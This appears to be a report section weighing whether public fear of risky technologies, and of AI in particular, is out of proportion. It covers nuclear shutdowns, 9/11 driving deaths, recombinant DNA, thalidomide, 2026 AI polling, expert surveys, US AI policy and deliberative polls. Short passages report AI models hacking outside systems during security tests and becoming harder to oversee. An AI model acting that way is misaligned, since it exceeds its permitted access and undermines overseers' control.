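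Deschenes, one of the three economists, reports in *Out of phase* (2022) that 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. This was four years after the immediate fright, and the anti-nuclear movement was by then about forty years old. He thinks the policy's popularity may reflect a lack of information, because people can picture a meltdown but can't trace a particular death to a particular chimney. Kahan would more likely attribute it to a value that Germans had held for decades. Surveying people after telling them about the estimated deaths would help to decide between these explanations.

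### Japan turns down the heating

Japan shut its reactors more gradually. By May 2012 none were running. Before the accident they had supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that those prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

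Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, and the projections Neidell and colleagues cite suggest about 130 eventual deaths from radiation. Most of the toll they attribute to the accident, more than 1,200 deaths, came from the evacuation. Many of the dead were old or ill people whom officials moved out of hospitals and care homes. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so the paper largely compares the deaths from one protective measure with the deaths from another. If both measures went too far, the case against fear is stronger than Neidell and colleagues make it. But some of the evacuation was surely necessary, and nobody could know in the first week how much radiation would escape.

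Other researchers disagree about how people died, and even about whether they did. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) finds that prices rose by 5 or 6 per cent a year and explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. It attributes most of the rest to government campaigns. Officials set savings targets of up to 15 per cent for each region and asked households to use fans instead of air conditioning, or at least to set it no lower than 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. The paper compares regions with higher and lower targets and links the campaigns to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, especially on very hot days.

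An earlier study, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues' *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (2017), found the reverse. It compared the years before and after the earthquake, up to 2012. In the 15 prefectures where electricity use fell most, deaths from heat fell by 5 to 9 per cent. Perhaps the talk of saving power came with enough warnings about heatstroke to protect people. He and Tanaka had more years of data, and their use of regional targets better separates the effect of the campaigns from that of everything else that changed after the disaster. But because two careful teams disagree about whether deaths rose or fell, a figure as exact as 7,710 deserves little confidence. No similar study contradicts Neidell and colleagues' estimate for cold weather, though it also leaves out any harm from the smoke of the fossil-fuel plants.

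Fear caused only part of the shortage, because the earthquake had wrecked several power stations. It was also reasonable to stop the reactors that survived. The government began with those in areas at high risk of earthquakes, and closed the others over the following months as the public grew more worried. The chairman of Japan's independent investigation called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen. Fukushima had a sea wall of 5.7 metres and kept its backup generators in basements. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, stood on higher ground behind a much taller wall and shut down safely. The regulators who had approved Fukushima had also approved Japan's other reactors, so officials had good reason to stop each one until someone had checked its wall and generators.

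These grounds would persuade someone who felt no fear, but they justify a pause of only months. The first reactor to meet the new safety rules did not restart until August 2015, and people paid the higher prices all that time.

### Driving instead of flying

Fear can also cause deaths without any government action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and some drove instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died on the roads, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes. Two years later, he extended the period to twelve months and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

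Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan calculated in 2003 that terrorists would have had to repeat the September 11 attacks about once a month for flying to become as dangerous as driving the same distance. Someone who avoided planes on 12 September couldn't rule out monthly attacks. By the following spring they were much harder to believe in, so people who were still avoiding planes then are the better example of fear distorting decisions.

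Estimates of how many people died because travelers drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks depend on how many road deaths one assumes would have happened anyway. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon accounted for weather, trends and other influences, and in 2009 they estimated as many as 2,300 deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues, also in 2009, doubted that extra driving was the cause, because they found no clear national increase in driving beyond the existing trend. In the Northeast, near the attacks, they found a rise in both road deaths and citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They suspected that stress had made people drive less safely.

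Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 by comparing states. After the September 11 attacks, driving had increased most where people had plenty of highways and cars, and road deaths had increased where driving did. Distance from New York explained less of the difference between states. This favours Gigerenzer's account, but it doesn't settle how many extra deaths there were or show that everyone who switched from flying to driving was afraid. Airlines had cut flights and security queues had grown, so a person with a three-hour drive may have decided that the airport was no longer worth the trouble.

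### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

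In this case, the experts were the ones who were afraid. About 150 scientists, lawyers and journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and many also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

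Public alarm came afterwards. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the work at Harvard and MIT and stopped the riskier experiments for several months. A panel of local citizens studied the subject and let the experiments go ahead with a few more safeguards. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed.

Meanwhile, scientists tested the danger directly. One team spliced the DNA of a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began relaxing its rules in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. In 1982 it approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

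James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA and who signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. Nobody has found any harm that it prevented, which supports his view if harm prevented is the standard. His view is less convincing if the standard is expected loss, given what was known in 1974. The chance of a new infectious cancer was unknown, waiting several months would do little harm, and researchers could design experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Under the rule that Kaivanto proposes for AI, a regulator should wait for better tests in these conditions. The scientists may also have averted a law, which politicians could have passed if they thought nobody was in charge, and which would have been harder to relax than guidelines.

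The episode is a weaker model in another respect, because Berg and the other organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They dealt well with the fears they chose to consider, but these were mostly ones that biologists could test.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the American drug company William S. Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA gave the application, which was expected to be easy to review, to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency.

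Under the law of the time, Merrell could sell thalidomide after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the company's evidence on safety was inadequate, and when it sent more, she objected again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness in their hands and feet. She asked Merrell whether a drug that damaged nerves might also harm a fetus. The company complained about her to her superiors. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors.

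Defenders of precaution are right to admire Kelsey, but there is little sign that she was frightened. She had an incomplete file and the authority to wait. That authority owed something to an earlier public scare. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than 100 people, many of them children. The outcry helped push a law through Congress the next year that required companies to show a drug was safe before they sold it. Public fear thus helped give the FDA the power that Kelsey later used calmly. This is close to the arrangement that Sunstein wants, though he puts more weight on the danger that the public will demand the wrong law.

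Fear may have produced a bad drug law in the United States in 1962. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The public was horrified, and in October Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing for stricter drug laws for years, mainly because he objected to high prices. But thalidomide did work as a sedative. Its problem was safety, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the change, and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics answered that the decline had started before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless.

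### Counting false alarms

A few stories can support any conclusion, so it would help to know how often alarms turn out to be false. The best-known attempt at a count is in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume study by the European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union. Its first volume (2001) describes asbestos, leaking radiation, overfishing and other hazards that governments were slow to control. For instance, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

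In the second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms and concluded that only four were. These were the 1976 campaign against swine flu in the United States, the attempt to restrict the sweetener saccharin, fears about eating irradiated food, and a blight of American maize that officials expected to return in 1971. In many of the other cases, they found that the danger was real, that scientists were still arguing about it, or that no government had acted on the alarm.

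Four in 88 is not the rate at which alarms turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list compiled by critics of regulation, not from all alarms or a random sample of them. Their result shows that these critics choose their examples carelessly. The count also depends on how a false alarm is defined. If a case qualifies only when scientists have established that there was no danger, every unresolved case counts in favour of precaution. An opponent could instead demand proof of harm, and the same cases would count against it.

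The agency's longer histories have a different limitation. Their editors chose hazards that scientists now understand well, and nearly all of these hazards turned out to be serious. The editors looked for examples of needless regulation for the first volume but said they found none robust enough to include. Readers can therefore learn from these histories how officials ignore true warnings, but can't use them to estimate how many of the warnings officials receive today are true.

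A false alarm may also have been a good decision. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed to resemble the one behind the pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated about 45 million people. No epidemic came, and the vaccine appeared to cause several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, of which some 30 people died. Suppose that there had been a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that would have killed 100,000 Americans, and that the vaccine would have saved half of them:

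- **Expected lives saved:** 1% × 50,000 = 500.
- **Lives lost to the vaccine:** about 30.

With these invented numbers, vaccination was the right choice by expected loss, even though it would have looked foolish afterwards in 99 cases out of 100. But the government had a better option, which was to make the vaccine, store it and wait to see whether the virus spread. In their 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision.

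### Cases whose ending is known

Critics and defenders of fear have both picked most of their examples after learning the outcomes. Sunstein writes about arsenic and asbestos pipe, where rules cost a great deal for each life they saved, and the European agency writes about asbestos in factories, where people died for lack of rules. Both sets of examples are accurate, but cases chosen because the fear proved right or groundless aren't evidence of how often fear is right.

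A larger sample would help with this, but it wouldn't replace the evidence that regulation removes. When a government bans a chemical, people stop using it, which leaves few exposed people to study. If the chemical would have caused 5,000 cancers, nobody can identify the people who were spared. If it was harmless, companies rarely pay to prove the safety of a product they can no longer sell. The two bans look much the same twenty years later. The follow-up studies at Love Canal had a similar problem.

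Failures to regulate are easier to see, at least when the harm is distinctive. A doctor who delivers several babies without arms will look for a cause. Air pollution kills far more people, but by heart attacks and lung disease that also have other causes, so researchers needed a computer model to find the German deaths. The historical record therefore probably exaggerates the harm from ignoring dramatic dangers, compared with the harm from ignoring less dramatic ones or blocking something useful.

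The most informative cases come from places that made different decisions about the same technology at about the same time. Japan's regional targets allowed He and Tanaka to make such a comparison. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the decision, because a country that bans something usually differs from its neighbours in other ways. They also require somebody to take the risk. Doctors have a good idea of what thalidomide would have done in the United States because West Germany and Britain sold it.

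## Whether public fear of AI is out of proportion, and whether policy follows it

Hansen and Tickner tried to sort warnings about older hazards into true and false alarms. Nobody can yet do this for AI, because most of the harms people fear have not happened and may never happen. But dozens of opinion polls can show how worried people are, a few surveys can show whether specialists share the worry, and a short list of laws and orders can show what governments have done about it.

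### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too quickly".

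*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, has the most alarming headline figure, with 73 per cent of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Eighty-six per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But when asked to choose which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

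The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,206 adults for CNN on 16 and 17 September. Three-quarters said AI's rapid growth made them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive group that advises campaigners on messaging, but its result is close to those of the neutral pollsters.

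Few of these people want to abandon the technology. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public fear of AI has grown less dramatically than headlines suggest. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a clear rise from the previous April (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). By September the figure was 53 per cent, even though OpenAI's models had hacked another company in the meantime. However, people did come to see the subject as more urgent. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the five issues that the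 president and Congress should focus on, 7 per cent included AI in December 2025 and 21 per cent did in October 2026.

### How the question changes the answer

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, either to be polite or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, 55 per cent did. When it offered diplomacy as an alternative, 33 per cent chose military strength.

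A well-known statement about AI has the same weakness. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom only about 40 per cent agreed. The students may have been more relaxed about AI, but less educated people also tend to agree more with survey statements regardless of content, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI. Agreeing also requires no trade-off, since a person can call any number of things a global priority.

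Quinnipiac avoided agree/disagree questions, but even slightly worried people can count as concerned on its question about survival. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity can reasonably say she is somewhat concerned. The 73 per cent therefore includes people like her as well as people who expect AI to kill them.

Pollsters also get higher figures when they leave out a middle option. In the CNN poll, 88 per cent were concerned and 12 per cent excited about AI possibly surpassing human intelligence. These figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently could not answer "both equally". Navigator, which allowed that answer, found 40 per cent more anxious than hopeful, 27 per cent more hopeful than anxious, and 26 per cent equally both. Even if everyone in the middle had chosen "more anxious", the total would have been 66 per cent, below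 CNN's 75 per cent for AI's rapid growth. The rest of the difference may come from CNN's phrase "fearful and concerned", which covers people with calm reservations as well as people who are terrified.

News reports can then inflate the result further. In *Are You Worried Too?*, Song (2026) used the 88 per cent figure to claim that nearly 90 per cent of Americans are deeply anxious about the advance of AI, but the figure concerned only machines that surpass human intelligence.

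When surveys ask better questions, the majority who say the government has done too little to regulate AI shrinks but remains. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. When asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65 per cent said too little, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Even among the 84 people with a very positive view of AI, a small group, 43 per cent said too little.

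The hardest test is to make people choose between things they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

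- **Objective:** to protect people from AI's harms, or to strengthen innovation.
- **Who writes the rules:** government authorities, or technology firms.
- **Level:** national, or international.

People chose proposals with the safety objective 12 percentage points more often than proposals with the innovation objective. Both proposals had the same objective in about 43 per cent of pairs, which narrows the gap. The figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time when the objectives differed.

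That is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than single-question polls suggest. In a Fox News poll from the same month, eight in ten American voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025). The two results are not directly comparable, because Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven countries. Even so, legislators should expect some of that 80 per cent support to disappear once a bill has costs and a named sponsor.

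### Fear, judgement or distrust

A person can call AI risky without feeling afraid of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and criticizes researchers for often using "perception", "attitude", "opinion" and "trust" interchangeably, although they mean different things. Pollsters rarely measure emotion, so the best available evidence is about what else correlates with support for regulation.

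In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want it regulated, and so were people who knew more about it. Left–right ideology made no difference, nor did trust in government or in technology firms. The finding about knowledge counts against the view that demand for rules comes from ignorance. But the survey measured knowledge with a three-question quiz, and the correct answer to one question was "Anthropic". People who know that name may well have learned it from a news story about the dangers of AI.

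The finding about risk is compatible with every account of fear, because the ratings don't distinguish fear from calm judgment. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and a frightened person and a calm insurance analyst might both choose six.

The finding about ideology also needs care, because other surveys find political differences. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. The results differ partly because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality and public ownership, not party. They also compared people who saw the same amount of risk. If politics influences how much risk people see, as Kahan believes, this comparison would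 hide much of its effect.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, come closer to measuring fear. They analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which included a question on whether respondents feared that AI would become uncontrollable. They used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers help predict others.

Fear of losing control of AI was by far the best predictor of whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was strict enough. Of those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48 per cent said the law was too weak, compared with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. But fear barely affected whether people wanted legal rules at all. The network's probabilities imply that about 91 per cent of the most fearful and about 88 per cent of the least fearful wanted them. Even among people who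 thought the EU law too strict, 73 per cent wanted some legal requirements.

In Germany, fear seems to have influenced how strict people wanted the rules to be, while nearly everyone wanted rules for other reasons. The survey can't show whether the fear or the opinion came first, since a person may fear losing control of AI because she thinks the law is weak. Many respondents probably held their opinions loosely. About 77 per cent had not heard of the EU law, yet only 8 per cent answered "don't know" when asked to judge it.

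People may also be weighing AI's benefits. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and four colleagues in Germany asked 1,100 people to rate 15 short scenarios each from a set of 71, such as AI making life-and-death decisions or keeping elderly people company. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that people on average saw more risk than benefit. But a scenario's perceived benefit predicted its overall verdict better than its perceived risk did, and the two together accounted for more than 96 per cent of the differences in verdict between scenarios.

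Brauner suggested that companies might win more acceptance by pointing to AI's benefits than by reducing its risks, and he called this controversial. It should be controversial, because the affect heuristic may make AI seem safer to people who have heard only that it is useful.

Participants also rated how likely each scenario was, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how risky they thought it was. This looks like Sunstein's probability neglect, but participants may have taken the question about risk to mean how bad the scenario would be if it happened, which is a reasonable reading.

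Some of the worry may not be specific to AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans to sort people into four groups by their answers about AI. The most worried group, which they call "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 per cent. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk drivers. Those hazards aren't caused by AI, so this suggests that some people are more inclined to worry in general, or to pick the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

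Navigator also found that 49 per cent of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who felt confident. The unease of a retired man whose savings have shrunk might be an incidental emotion that has spread to AI, whereas a translator who is losing clients to a chatbot is afraid of AI itself.

Distrust is at least as widespread as fear. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between a person's distrust of the companies and their support for rules. Distrust may have more effect on whom people want to write the rules. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per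 cent chose independent experts and 21 per cent chose AI companies.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

If fear misdirects attention, talk of human extinction should make people care less about the harms AI is already causing. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead.

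Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant read either no headlines or five on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

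The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms. The only sign of reduced concern was in the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third study.

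Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. This is consistent with the Quinnipiac poll two years later, in which more people worried about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. Reading five headlines about the end of humanity shifted responses by only a quarter of a point, which is also evidence against the idea that the public is panicking.

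The experiments rule out a simple version of the distraction argument, in which worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. They are weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend the same month on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the finding leaves open how such warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also can't show what years of alarming news might do, because participants read only five headlines, once, on a screen.

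### The public and the experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI specialists the same questions. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of the specialists. More than half of the specialists expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years, but only 17 per cent of the public did.

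The public looks too pessimistic about AI if specialists are the benchmark, but the specialists had chosen to work on AI and many earned a good living from it, which gave them reasons for optimism that have little to do with evidence. The two groups hardly differed on policy. Asked whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the specialists said too little. Since people who felt very differently about AI reached the same view about regulation, it is hard to argue that fear alone explains the public's view.

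Specialists disagree more about catastrophe. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts considered the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that "the biggest risk is that people rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible". Another wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

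The wording of a question affects experts' answers as well as the public's. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to come about because humans could not control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

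With such varied estimates, expected loss can support almost any level of fear. If the outcome is the death of all eight billion people:

- **A 5 per cent chance:** 5% × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths.
- **A one-in-a-million chance:** 0.0001% × 8 billion = 8,000 expected deaths, or less than three months of deaths on American roads.

The first estimate implies that the quarter of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned about AI's threat to survival have badly misjudged the danger, while the second implies that the 38 per cent who were very concerned have done so.

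Tests of AI systems narrow the range a little. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Such incidents make it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as science fiction, though the harm was nowhere near catastrophic.

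In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its risks. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misbehaviour had been low that July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. In November it estimated that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that they were becoming harder to oversee. Terror of the July 2026 models was therefore probably out of proportion to the evidence, but METR's findings are compatible with worry about the models of 2028, which may no longer be too limited to cause a catastrophe.

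There is still no agreed benchmark for how afraid people should be. Past deaths reveal little about the risk of a new technology, and calculating expected loss requires a probability, on which specialists' estimates differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Pollsters also seldom ask people how likely they think a disaster is or what they would give up to prevent it. Without those answers, nobody can say whether 73 per cent is too many people or too few.

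### From opinion to law

California has gone further than the federal government, but its law is not extreme, even if fear helped to produce it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But the companies write the protocols themselves, which is less strict than the independent standards that 86 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted.

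Federal policy moved against the public's caution about AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A week later, Fox News published a poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI.

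The order was partly in line with public opinion. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, and a voter could reasonably want one national rule in place of fifty state ones. But the order attacked the state rules before Congress had passed a national one. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May 2026, nearly eight in ten voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The order Trump signed in June only asked companies to submit their models voluntarily.

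On 4 October 2026 the president announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. This was less than three weeks after he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, within two weeks of the CNN and Quinnipiac polls, and a month before the midterm elections. The timing suggests that public worry had some influence but doesn't prove it, because the summer's hacking incidents would have given him the same reason to act regardless of the polls. The task force also didn't require any company to do anything differently. Three days later, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters still wanted new regulations, though some of them may have answered before the announcement.

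Sunstein expects officials to give frightened voters the protection they demand. Voters in the United States have demanded protection from AI, but officials mostly have not provided it.

One reason is that many people can share a worry without feeling it strongly. In the CNN poll, 64 per cent of registered voters said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. But when Navigator made people choose five priorities, 21 per cent chose AI and 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. A member of Congress who ignores AI may therefore lose very few votes, even if she annoys most of her voters. Voters who trust neither party on AI also have little reason to switch parties over it.

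Companies that oppose a rule, by contrast, care about it a great deal and can pay lobbyists. AI has also not yet had a disaster with victims whom everyone can picture, like those that preceded the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Years of general unease about AI may therefore affect Congress less than a single disaster would, and laws passed right after a disaster might be worse because they were written in a hurry.

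Differences between countries also count against a simple link from opinion to law. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI was higher in the United States than in Germany, yet Germany is subject to the EU's AI law and the United States has no equivalent. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the approaches they compared, the American one fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. The survey covered seven countries, which is too few to establish a rule, and support was high in all of them. But if fear were the main force behind AI regulation, it would be hard to explain why Germany has such a law and the United States does not.

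This evidence shows that a frightened public is not enough to bring about regulation, but not that fear has no effect on it. The German survey suggests that fear affects how strict people want the rules to be, and politicians may give in to it later. The main obstacles to regulation were party politics, lobbying and the president's wish to stay ahead of China. Sunstein might welcome the delay, but the insulated experts he recommends did not cause it. The president's wish also reflects a fear, that of falling behind China, but only two in ten voters in the Fox News poll put staying ahead first.

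## Whether structured public discussion improves judgement

Most people who tell a pollster that AI worries them have had only a few seconds to think about it and have not heard the case against their answer. In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll as a way to learn what the public would think about an issue after studying and discussing it. If people still fear a technology after that, officials have more reason to take the fear seriously.

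### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. A polling organisation recruits a random sample of the public and asks for their opinions before they have read anything.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance.
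3. The participants meet, usually over a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. Moderators see that each group hears both sides, and keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining a discussion. If both groups change their minds, the news may be the cause.

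A citizens' assembly also starts from random selection, but its members usually meet over several weekends and have to agree on a recommendation. British Columbia's had about 160 members. A government can adopt the text an assembly writes, whereas a deliberative poll produces only percentages. But the poll puts less pressure on people to agree, so someone who is still frightened on the last day can say so privately on a form.

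### America in One Room

The best-known American trial took place in Dallas in September 2019, when 526 registered voters spent a weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters served as controls. The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of these and moved closer on 22 of them. On 20, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly moved.

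The table gives the average ratings for six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.5 | 8.9 → 9.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |
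| Expand oil and gas production | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.9 → 3.2 |

Republicans and Democrats each moved towards the other party's position on some proposals. Republicans became much more sympathetic to refugees, and Democrats turned against an expensive idea from one of their own presidential candidates. The environmental proposals, which are the closest to technology policy, produced the smallest average shift of the five subjects. On the last two in the table, the parties moved slightly further apart, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

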